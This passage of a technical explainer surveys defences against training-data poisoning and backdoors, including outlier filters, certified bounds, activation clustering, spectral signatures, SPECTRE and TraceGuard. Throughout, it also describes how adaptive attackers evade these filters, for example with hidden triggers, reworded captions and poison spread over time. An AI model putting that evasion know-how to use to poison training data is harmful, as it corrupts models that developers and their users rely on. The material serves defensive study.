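An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate an example from the rest. To build one tree, the software draws a random sample, often of 256 examples. It picks a feature at random and a random value within that feature's range, and divides the sample there. It keeps dividing each part until every example is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. Unusual examples tend to end up alone after only a few cuts. With h(x) for the average number of cuts across all the trees, the score is

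s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

where c(n) is the average expected for a sample of n examples, about 10.2 when n is 256. An example that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, while one that takes only 4 scores 0.76.

Developers either set a cut-off on the score or specify what share of the data to flag, and the second option requires them to guess how much of it is poisoned. The method needs little computation because it calculates no distances. With 100 trees, each eight levels deep, scoring Harbour's 48,000 reviews takes at most about 38 million comparisons. The method relies on poison being rare and having unusual feature values. In its basic form it ignores labels, so it would miss an ordinary review with a false label.

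A backdoor may not need unusual values. *CatBack* (2025) tested an isolation forest on two tabular datasets containing backdoor examples, and the forest flagged none of the poisoned rows. DBSCAN, which groups examples into dense clusters and flags those left over, did little better. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.02.

### Filters that learn from trusted data

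Outlier filters did much better in an earlier test by Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. Their defence learns what normal examples look like from a trusted set:

1. Divide the trusted set by label.
2. Score the trusted examples in each class with an outlier detector.
3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores, such as the 99th, which only 1% of trusted examples exceed.
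4. Score each new example against the trusted examples with the same label, and discard it if its score is above the threshold.

They trained linear classifiers to recognise spam in Spambase, a public set of emails, and to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a set of digit images. The clean training sets had 200 emails and 800 digits. The attack was designed to do as much damage as possible, but took no account of filters. These are the average error rates, in per cent, with the threshold at the 99th percentile:

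| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 19.5 | 3.7 | 39.1 |
| Distance to fifth neighbour | 11.4 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Distance to nearest of 20 random trusted examples | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| One-class support vector machine | 11.4 | 13.7 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

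The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the trusted data. The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data is around an example with how densely packed it is around the example's neighbours. The best filters removed almost all the damage on Spambase and most of it on MNIST, where the error rate was still nearly twice the rate with clean data. Comparing each new example with only 20 trusted ones worked about as well as searching the whole trusted set and took much less computation.

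The local outlier factor was the best filter on Spambase and the worst on MNIST, where lowering its threshold to the 90th percentile increased the error to 15.5%. Paudice and colleagues attribute the poor MNIST results to the difficulty of estimating density with 784 features. A developer who does not know what attack to expect has no obvious way to choose the right detector.

False labels on otherwise genuine examples were harder to find. In one example with 20% poison on Spambase, the filter reduced the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%, undoing less than half the damage. Without a filter, these attacks do less harm than more detectable ones, but more of their poison gets past a filter. Paudice and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to balance damage against the risk of detection.

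The trusted sets were as large as the clean training sets, so, as in the digit experiment by Baracaldo and colleagues, a developer could train on the trusted data alone. On Spambase, that would give an error of about 11%, as low as with the best filter. The experiments did not test whether a small trusted set could screen a much larger collection.

### Filters against an adaptive attacker

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the attacker did take filters into account. Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. The paper tested five filters, which scored examples by

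- distance from the class centroid;
- distance from the centroid, measured only along the line that joins the two centroids;
- loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included;
- distance from the main directions in which the data varies;
- distance to the fifth nearest neighbour.

Each filter discarded 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The researchers tested each attack against every filter separately and judged it by its result against the most effective one. All the models were linear support vector machines.

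| Dataset | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison and the most effective filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam and legitimate emails) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (images of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

All five filters therefore failed on the two text datasets. On Enron, about 124 poisoned emails were enough to multiply the error by eight.

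The centroid filter was essential because, without a limit on distance, the attacker could change the model as much as they liked. Measuring along the line between the centroids mattered most for the images, since without it 1% poison would have raised the MNIST error to 4%. The filters based on neighbours and on the main directions of variation added almost nothing. Poisoned examples that resemble one another are each other's nearest neighbours, so none looks isolated. The loss filter is similarly vulnerable because a model trained on the poison can learn to fit it well.

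Koh and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function than the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. The text models used only word counts, so a poisoned email did not have to form sentences, and a human reader might have spotted it at once. The results do not show how well the same attacks would work on neural networks.

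Older attacks that were not designed to evade filters all failed against these five. Filters are therefore useful against careless attackers, but stopping an old attack is poor evidence that a filter will stop a new one. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) extends this warning to regression models, which predict a number instead of a class.

Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that outlier filters depend on arbitrary thresholds and on distances that become less informative as the number of features grows. They instead train a model on all the data and compute the likelihood it assigns to each example's given label. They then sort the examples by likelihood, place the cut-off at the steepest rise, discard the examples below it, and repeat. They report false positive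 and false negative rates at least 50% lower than those of earlier defences, with up to 10% of the data poisoned.

Müller and colleagues' filter removes the need to guess how much data is poisoned, but low likelihood is nearly the same as high loss, and Koh and colleagues had already shown that poisoned data can have low loss. Müller and colleagues tested the filter against label flips and a strong attack on the model, neither designed to evade it.

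### Bounds on the damage

Since nobody can test every possible attack, a developer might prefer a limit on how much damage any attack could do. The same three researchers had proposed a way to calculate one a year earlier. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a developer who discards everything outside a permitted region F and trains on what remains. D is the clean data, and ε is the number of poisoned examples as a fraction of the clean ones. For any model θ, the worst loss an attacker can cause is approximately no more than

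U(θ) = average loss of θ on D + ε × (highest loss of θ on any example in F)

The first term is the loss without an attack. The second assumes that every poisoned example is the worst one the filter would let through. Because the bound holds for any θ, an algorithm can search for the θ that makes it smallest.

Suppose the clean loss is 0.05, ε is 0.03 and the worst example the filter permits has a loss of 2. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. In the loss function they used, every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so this also limits the error rate to about 11%. If a looser filter permitted an example with a loss of 20, the bound would be 0.65, which is almost useless.

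The calculation assumes that the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter does not discard clean examples that matter. The loss must also be convex, as it is for support vector machines but not for neural networks, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The calculation also needs the clean data, which a developer under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a tool for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

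"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tests an ideal filter that knows the true centroids. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the upper bound on the error was 7% for the MNIST digits and 10% for Dogfish, and the most damaging attack found caused only 4% error. But on IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter.

They attribute the difference largely to IMDB's 89,527 features, many of them irrelevant to the label. A simplified example shows why this helps an attacker. With 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, clean examples lie about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. A poisoned example could match the centre in every feature but one, differ from it by 90 in that feature, and still be closer to the centre than most clean examples.

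Koh and colleagues doubt that even a perfect model of the clean data would be enough to stop such attacks, because an attacker can skew an average using only plausible values, as the poison at 1.9 did. They also note that ordinary training methods put no limit on the loss of a single example, so a few poisoned examples can outweigh many clean ones. Minimising the number of mistakes directly would limit the damage, but it is computationally very hard. Poison making up a share ε of the data could then add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training data. For 3% poison, that is 3.1 percentage points, whereas Enron's error rose by about 21.

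Other certified defences change the training method instead of filtering the data. One approach divides the dataset into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. An added example can affect only one part, and so only one vote. If 1,000 models vote 620 to 380, each poisoned example can narrow the gap by at most two votes, so 119 of them cannot change the answer. The drawback is that each of the 1,000 models would learn from only 48 of Harbour's reviews. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines this approach.

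*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) offers a guarantee about detecting attacks rather than limiting their damage. Its statistical test, the Conformal Separability Test, is meant to detect any attack that meets the paper's definition of "effective". In experiments it detected Witches' Brew, an attack that makes a model misclassify a chosen image without altering that image or its label in the training set. The paper also reports that the test discards little good data. If the result holds up, it would considerably narrow an attacker's options, but an attack that doesn't meet the definition could still do some harm.

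### When the threshold comes from suspect data

The ideal filter used the true centroids, but a real filter usually has to estimate them from data that may contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centroids this way, the MNIST and Dogfish models were still safe with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, the attack raised the MNIST error to 40%, far above the 7% bound for the ideal filter, and the Dogfish error to 22%. The poison had moved the centroids, which shifted the region that the filter permitted.

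The same thing happens in the example with single numbers. Suppose the filter now calculates the mean and standard deviation from all the data it receives, and discards anything more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. If 20% of the data is poison at 10, the mean becomes 2 and the standard deviation about 4.1, so the filter discards only points more than 8.03 from the mean. The poison is 8 away, so it passes. It moves the mean by 2, whereas the same amount of poison at 1.9 would move it by 0.38. Once the poison makes up about 21% of the data, it passes however far it is from the clean data.

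Discarding a fixed percentage has a different weakness, because the developer doesn't know how much of the data is poison. If 10% of the data is poison at 6 and the filter removes the farthest 5%, half of the poison stays, and the mean is still off by about 0.32. Raising the percentage removes more poison but also more clean data.

The median is harder to move than the mean. If the clean values follow a standard normal distribution and 20% of the dataset is poison placed at 10, the median shifts by 0.32 and the mean by 2. The median works less well with many features, because, as Koh and colleagues note, the error of many traditional robust estimates grows with the square root of the number of features.

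Paudice and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the threshold on trusted data, but warn that an attacker who can poison that data can poison the detector too. Provenance records are another possible reference. Koh and colleagues describe how Cretu and colleagues (2008) used the time at which each example entered the dataset, reasoning that an attack usually takes up a short part of a long collection period. Harbour could set its threshold on reviews from other weeks and apply it to the week under test. An attacker could respond by spreading the poison over many months, so that every week contains some.

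Researchers have studied such gradual attacks on detectors that monitor industrial equipment and regularly learn from new readings. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that detectors based on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings, were harder to poison than models for recognising images or malware. Other detectors have done worse. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites work in which poison shifted what a detector based on the main directions of variation in its data treated as normal. It also notes that studies of poisoning industrial detectors concentrate on those that learn continuously, although many operators build theirs from archived logs. Harbour would also be learning from an archive if it fitted a filter to its stored reviews, and any poison already there would help define what counts as normal.

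## Flagging poisoned examples by how a trained model represents them

The outlier filters described above measure features that someone chose before training, such as word counts or pixel brightness. A neural network learns its own features, as training adjusts its layers until the last layer's representation makes the labels easy to predict. A backdoor can make poisoned examples stand out in that representation even when their pixels look ordinary.

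Suppose an attacker takes photographs of cars, adds one brown pixel to each, and labels them "cat". The pixel is tiny compared with the normal variation between photographs, so a detector that compares pixels will miss it. But nothing else in these photographs explains the label, so training teaches the network to respond strongly to the pixel. In the later layers, the marked cars can then form a group apart from the real cats. Two teams built detectors based on this effect in 2018.

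### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for two groups within each class. Their method has six steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Pass every training example through it and record the representation in the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the representations by label.
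4. Compress each one to ten numbers, which makes the distances more informative.
5. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

When 10% of the MNIST digit data was poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, below the roughly 90% that calling every image clean would have scored. The method made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews, which were a first test on text.

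Step 6 is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The most reliable retrains the network without one cluster and then classifies the examples in it. If the cluster was clean, the new network should mostly agree with the given labels. If it was poison, the network should mostly assign the class that the images really came from. The score divides the number of examples classified as their given label by the number classified as the most common other label, and a score below 1 indicates poison. The two cheaper tests look at the size of the smaller cluster and at the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the clusters separate. For the ten classes that Chen and colleagues examined with and without poison, the results were:

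| Test | Range with poison | Range without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Score after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only retraining separates poisoned from clean data by a wide margin. Their silhouette scores overlap, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. However, retraining takes much more computation because a developer has to repeat it for each suspect cluster.

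After finding the poisoned images, Chen and colleagues corrected their labels and continued training the network. This removed the backdoor after 14 passes through the corrected images, whereas training a new network took 80 passes through the full dataset.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) give each example a score instead of dividing the class in two:

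1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Take the representations R(xᵢ) of all the examples in one class, and subtract their average R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other classes, and train a new network on what remains.

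The score is

sᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

This works if the poison itself creates the direction of greatest variance. When a share ε of a class is shifted by a distance Δ from the rest, the variance in the direction of the shift rises by

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction and 5% of the class is poison with a shift of 4. The poison adds a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76 along the shift, so the total in that direction is 1.76 and v points along it. With a shift of 1, the extra variance is only about 0.05. Chance variation can easily hide that, since 5,000 clean examples with 64 features would show a variance of about 1.24 in some direction.

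The developer has to guess an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times that number. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned examples, they would remove 375 if the guess were exactly 250. If the clean and poisoned examples each follow a normal distribution and the shift is 4, this would catch about 236 of the 250, along with 139 clean examples. With a shift of 1, it would catch only about a fifth of the poisoned examples, even if the developer knew the right direction.

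Tran and colleagues also prove that the method can separate the two groups whenever Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. At 5% poison and a variance of 1, this guarantee requires a shift of at least about 11, so it does not cover the shift of 4, although the method would work well there. The bound is loose because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, and because Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant.

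Rare poison is a more serious problem, because at 0.1% of a class, a shift of 4 adds a variance of only 0.016. Activation clustering has a similar weakness, since k-means is designed to find the split that accounts for the most variance. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud with a variance of 1 in half accounts for about 0.64. Separating out poison with a shift of 4 accounts for 0.76 when the poison is 5% of the data, but only 0.16 when it is 1%. At 1%, k-means would probably cut the clean data in half and leave the poison inside one of the halves.

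Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark such as a pixel or an X, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. Before the defence, the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images. One round of removal left fewer than ten poisoned images in most runs. After retraining, the network gave marked images the attacker's label at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. The worst detection result was for the weakest backdoor, where 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. These were too few to keep the backdoor working, and its success rate fell from 74% to 2%.

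These results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Tran and colleagues report them for the layer at which it removed the most poison on average. A developer who doesn't know which images are poisoned cannot choose a layer that way. The procedure also removes the same number of images from every class. With ten classes and 250 poisoned images in one of them, it discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. On CIFAR-10, these removals hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images.

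Genuine subgroups within a class could also produce a direction of high variance. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets", and the method still removed almost all the poison. Chen and colleagues got similar results after merging the digits 7, 8 and 9. They suggest that a network which learns one label for all three never has to tell them apart. But the subgroups in these merged classes were large. If a network did represent a genuine 5% minority differently from the rest of its class, the formula would give that minority the same high scores as poison.

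### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures fail when clean examples vary more in some other direction than the data varies along the poison's direction. Suppose pictures of cats differ mainly in their backgrounds, with a variance of 9 in that direction instead of 1. The variance along the poison's direction is still 1.76, so v points along the background direction and the scores reveal little about the poison.

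Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, rescale the representations first:

1. Take the representations of one class, as before.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ (the variances and how the features vary together) of the clean examples, using robust methods that limit how far a minority can pull the estimates.
3. Rescale the data so that clean examples would have a variance of 1 in every direction.
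4. Score examples along the directions where the variance is still unusually high, remove those with the highest scores, and retrain.

The rescaling, known as whitening, is

z = Σ̂^(−1/2) (R(x) − μ̂)

In the example, it reduces the variance of the backgrounds from 9 to 1 and leaves the variance in the poison's direction at about 1.76, so the poison now stands out. The covariance estimate must be robust, because an ordinary one would include the extra variance from the poison and scale that direction down to 1 as well, erasing the signal.

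Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor in every benchmark case where the attack had succeeded, including cases that defeated earlier methods. This result covers only the attacks included in the benchmark. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later tested SPECTRE on distilled datasets, which replace a large training set with a few synthetic images. It worked on some of them, such as one made from photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on those made from another image set, STL10, even though the testers had specified which class to search. Distilled images are unusual data, so these failures suggest that the original result may not extend to other kinds of data, but they don't refute it.

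### Poison that does not separate

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade activation clustering, because an attacker who controls only the data cannot know exactly how the developer will train the network. Tran and colleagues were a little more guarded, writing that spectral signatures are "a certain barrier" to designing a backdoor and that an undetectable attack would have to prevent these signatures from forming.

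*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack in which the poisoned images look correctly labelled and do not show the trigger. The paper tested the spectral signatures defence on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which class to search. The model's representations of poisoned and clean images barely separated. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images flagged per class was poisoned, and in the best case the defence found about half of the poisoned images.

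Subtle triggers can have a similar effect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10, which one clustering defence could not separate well. Tran and colleagues also used single-pixel triggers and removed most of the poison, so trigger size alone does not determine whether such defences work. In a test in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores could not distinguish clean images from images with triggers. This test is less informative because its triggers exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted, so nothing in training would have led the network to group such images separately.

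Qi and colleagues (2023) challenged the assumption directly. They showed that an adaptive attacker can make the representations of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones while the backdoor still works. The proof by Tran and colleagues does not rule this out. It shows that a large shift makes poison detectable, not that every working backdoor needs a large shift. An attacker could, for example, add some images that contain the trigger but have correct labels. The trigger would then be a weaker clue to the target label during training, and the network would have less reason to exaggerate it. Separation is therefore a common side effect of simple attacks and not something a backdoor requires. (A later section covers what can be proved about undetectable poison.)

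Later defences rely less on poisoned examples separating from clean ones by themselves. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several. ASSET (2023) runs an optimisation that pushes clean and poisoned examples apart, and it works out how many to remove so that the developer doesn't have to guess. Cognitive Distillation (2023) searches each image for a small pattern that is enough to preserve the model's output. A trigger is often such a pattern. DataElixir (2024) keeps suspicious images but reconstructs them with an image generator and assigns new labels. Other methods use a separate model to check an image against its text, so they don't depend on how the poisoned network represents the image.

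### Captioned images

Image generators learn from captioned images, as do models such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared representation space. Captions do not divide the data into classes, so activation clustering and spectral signatures have no class to examine. A poisoned image-caption pair can also look plausible on its own.

Suppose that Harbour Data also sells captioned hotel photographs, and that an attacker adds 300 pictures of pools, lobbies and bedrooms whose captions all mention the same hotel brand. Each caption fits its picture, but the 300 captions resemble one another while the pictures do not. TraceGuard looks for this kind of pattern. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can disguise each example but still needs the poisoned examples to push the model in the same direction, and that this shared effect is harder to hide.

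TraceGuard uses public CLIP encoders to represent the images and captions, so the developer doesn't have to train on the suspect data first. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar images and the ten most similar captions. One of its measures is

support(i) = average similarity between caption i and the captions of the ten images nearest to image i

A second measure reverses the roles of images and captions. Two more compare the neighbourhoods in the two kinds of data. The last two record how often the pair's most common phrase occurs in the collection, and how much the support rises when one phrase is deleted. In Harbour's case, deleting the brand name would make a pool's caption more like those of other pools.

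Li and colleagues checked this reasoning by weakening five attacks while keeping the number of poisoned examples the same. The measures separated poison from clean data more clearly as the attacks became stronger. Similarity between an image and its own caption helped little, detecting at most 13% of the poison in any of the five attacks at a 5% false positive rate. No single new measure was enough either. Phrase frequency detected all the poison in one attack, but the best measure against the BadCLIP attack detected only 28%.

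The filter therefore combines them:

1. Rank every pair on the six measures, and combine these into five rankings.
2. Count how many rankings place the pair in their top 10%.
3. Choose the ranking whose top pairs also do well in the others.
4. Choose how much of that ranking to treat as suspicious.
5. Look for phrases that many suspicious pairs share but that are uncommon elsewhere, or for a sharp drop in the measures, and use them to form alternative sets.
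6. Remove whichever set stands out most from the rest of the data.

For step 4, let p be the share of examples selected and c the difference between the average count inside and outside the selection. TraceGuard maximises p(c − 2) over selections in which c is at least 1. If the top 5% have an average count of 4 and the rest 0.3, the value is 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085. If the top 10% average 2.9 and the rest 0.2, it is 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the filter starts with the smaller set. This method doesn't require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

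Li and colleagues tested four filters on 19 poisoned collections. CLIPScore removes pairs whose image and caption are dissimilar, VDC uses vision-language models to look for contradictions between them, and Detect-CLIP looks for unusual density around an example. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4 | 5.4 |
| VDC | 46.9 | 23.0 |
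| CLIPScore | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4 | 3.8 |

TraceGuard's recall was at least 90% on every collection, and its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 16.2%. On the collection poisoned with the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard removed 5% of the data, including all the poisoned examples, but only about 6% of the removed data was poisoned.

High recall did not always stop the attack. After training on the filtered data, the attack success rate (or the nearest equivalent for that attack) was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases and at most 10% in 17. One of those 17, the CorruptEncoder attack, does not show that filtering helped, because it succeeded only 0.02% of the time without a filter and 1.66% with one. For ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all of the poison in a separate run lowered it to 1.55%, so the remaining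 9% was enough to sustain the attack.

### Adaptive attackers and other conditions

Li and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of TraceGuard and let them modify three of the attacks. The attackers could alter the images to make the neighbourhoods agree, vary the wording of the captions, or do both. These are some of the results, in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Attack | Change | Recall | Success without filter | Success with filter |
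|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 100 | 87.4 | 4.2 |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 100 | 87.3 | 9.0 |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and altered images | 1 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 100 | 26.5 | 1.6 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 12.7 | 33.9 | 16.5 |

BadCLIP++ supports the argument behind TraceGuard, since the attacker avoided detection only by ruining the attack. The Text-Guided Backdoor contradicts that argument, because two slightly different versions of the wording hid most of the poisoned examples without weakening the attack on average. Recall clearly fell, but the apparent increase in the attack's success rate, from 26.5% to 33.9%, may be chance because success rates varied widely between runs.

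The choice of encoder is a larger concern. All the main results use one version of CLIP, but Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other encoders. Averaging their figures over the 19 collections gives a recall of about 72% for the best alternative and 28% for the worst, compared with 98.4% for the default. Recall on BadCLIP++ was 100% with one alternative and 1% with another. The settings were the same throughout and seem to suit the default encoder better than the others, so a developer using another encoder cannot count on recall of 90%.

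TraceGuard's detection rate also depended on the makeup of the collection. When Li and colleagues resampled the BadCLIP++ data with different amounts of poison, TraceGuard missed all of it at each of the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, while discarding 10% of the data. Low poison rates alone cannot explain this, because TraceGuard found all the poison in the original collection, which contained only about 0.3%. When they mixed four attacks in one collection, TraceGuard found most of the poison from three of them but almost none from BadCLIP++.

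TraceGuard also removes examples from clean data. It discarded 5% to 10% of three clean collections, and 20% of a clean mixture drawn equally from four sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from one source and 6% of those from another. Li and colleagues warn that removal does not prove malice and that unequal removal can change a dataset's composition. A developer who applied TraceGuard without checking could badly distort the balance of a clean dataset. With a provenance record for each pair, the developer could at least see which sources were losing the most data.

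The measured stages took three to four hours in total on the largest collection, which has about 592,000 pairs. LAION-5B has roughly 10,000 times as many pairs, so a developer would need to spread the work across many machines.

### Data that other models have selected

People do not inspect billions of images one by one, so developers use trained models to choose training data for new models. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three ways of doing this. LAION extracts images and their captions from Common Crawl and keeps the pairs whose CLIP similarity is high enough. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing selection methods, provides 12.8 billion pairs, and one of its standard filters keeps the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity. The DINOv2 project searched 1.2 billion web images, without using captions, for ones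 similar to those in curated collections such as ImageNet, which produced a training set of 142 million images. DINOv2 is a self-supervised model, meaning that it learns from images without human labels.

These methods remove mismatched or irrelevant images, but CLIPScore was uneven at catching poison. It found more than 90% of the poison in six of the 19 collections that Li and colleagues tested, but less than 10% in ten others, where the captions were mostly plausible. To get past DINOv2's method, a poisoned image would need to resemble one of the trusted starting images, and an image with a small trigger may still do so.

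Gupta and Passerone propose an extra check between selection and training. They represent each image with ImageBind, a pretrained model, and pass the representation to a simple classifier trained on clean and poisoned images. They compared four kinds of classifier, each trained on five different shares of the data, using 176,200 images and three attacks. Support vector machines did best, including on two collections of face photographs that differed from the training data.

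Gupta and Passerone's detector looks for known attacks, whereas the other methods in this section look for structure that any attack might leave. It therefore doesn't need to assume that poisoned examples form a separate group within their class, and it can classify a single image without the rest of the dataset. However, the developer needs examples of each kind of attack beforehand. Gupta and Passerone suggest adding a new detector whenever a new attack appears, much as antivirus companies add signatures for new viruses, but the first dataset poisoned by a new attack would not have this protection.

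## Finding bias in training data

Anomaly detectors can miss a skew in the labels just as they miss one in a dataset's proportions, because nearly all the data shares it. Suppose that Harbour Data's contractors, who all live in Ireland, label "The room was perhaps a little warm" as positive, although the foreign guest who wrote it meant it as a complaint. If they consistently mislabel similar reviews this way, a trained network will represent those reviews like other positive ones, and only a review that someone happened to label correctly will look unusual.

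The right check depends on the kind of bias:

| Kind of bias | Example in Harbour's reviews | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | Few reviews by foreign guests | Compare the group's share of the data with its share of a reference population |
| Skewed labels | Polite complaints labelled positive | Look for labels that a model confidently contradicts, and count them by group |
| False association | Most hostel reviews are complaints, so the model treats the word "hostel" as negative | Search for subgroups where the model fails, such as happy hostel guests |

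### Comparing the data with a reference population

This check has four steps:

1. Choose the population that the model should serve.
2. Choose a provenance field that identifies the groups, such as country or language.
3. Compare each group's share of the data with its share of the population.
4. Repeat the comparison after every filter, because a filter can change the shares.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple measure, the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. Men make up 68% of Adult, a popular dataset for predicting income, so the difference is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. For a model meant to serve men and women equally, it should be near zero. Step 1 still requires judgement, because Harbour could reasonably choose all hotel guests or only those who write reviews.

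For languages, Mahari and colleagues score each country k by how well a collection of datasets covers what its people speak:

S_k = Σ over languages l of (share of people in k who speak l × number of datasets containing l)

A country's language coverage can be scored by multiplying the share of its population that speaks each language by the number of datasets containing that language, then adding the results. If 70% of a country speaks a language found in 1,000 datasets and 40% speaks one found in five, the score is 700 + 2 = 702. In an audit of fine-tuning data that used this score, English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, while coverage of Asia, Africa and South America was sparse. The score can overstate coverage, since a dataset with a few sentences in a language counts as much as one written entirely in it. Text in the languages of poorer countries also nearly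 always came from North American or European creators and websites. To detect this, a developer needs the source field as well as the language field.

The Data Provenance Initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), also examined where dataset creators are based. It counted 67 countries and measured how evenly they contribute using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country contributes equally and approaches 1 if one country contributes everything.

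| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for creators' countries | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Share from North American and European organisations | 93% of tokens | 61% of hours | 60% of hours |
| Share from African and South American organisations | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% |

The numbers of countries and languages have risen every year, but no Gini coefficient for countries has changed significantly since 2013. Among the measures of language, only the spread of text across language families improved. A few large multilingual projects account for most of that gain, and most newer datasets still contain a single language.

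"Country" here means where the organisation that made the dataset has its headquarters, so Swahili recordings published by an American university would count as American. One dataset can also shift a region's share. Asian organisations account for 39% of the speech hours, mostly because of a single collection, YODAS. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that private datasets may fill some of the gaps.

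A dataset's collection method can reveal a skew that its country field does not. YouTube supplied 71% of the video data and 69% of the speech data in the audit, so a developer who combines datasets from ten countries may still have data mainly from people who post on YouTube.

An auditor can sometimes estimate provenance fields that nobody recorded. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this for C4, whose English version contains 365 million documents from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. It estimated each page's country from its server's location, and the page's date from when the Internet Archive first recorded it. In a random sample, 51.3% of the pages were on servers in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each have tens of millions of English speakers, but they hosted only 3.4%, 0.06%, 0.03% and 0.1% as many pages as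 the United States, respectively. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in America.

The dates showed that about 92% of the pages were from 2011 to 2019, although the Internet Archive had recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses. The website field showed that the largest single source was Google's collection of patents. More than a tenth of these patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of them were probably machine translations, and a model trained on C4 would learn some of its English from them.

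### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

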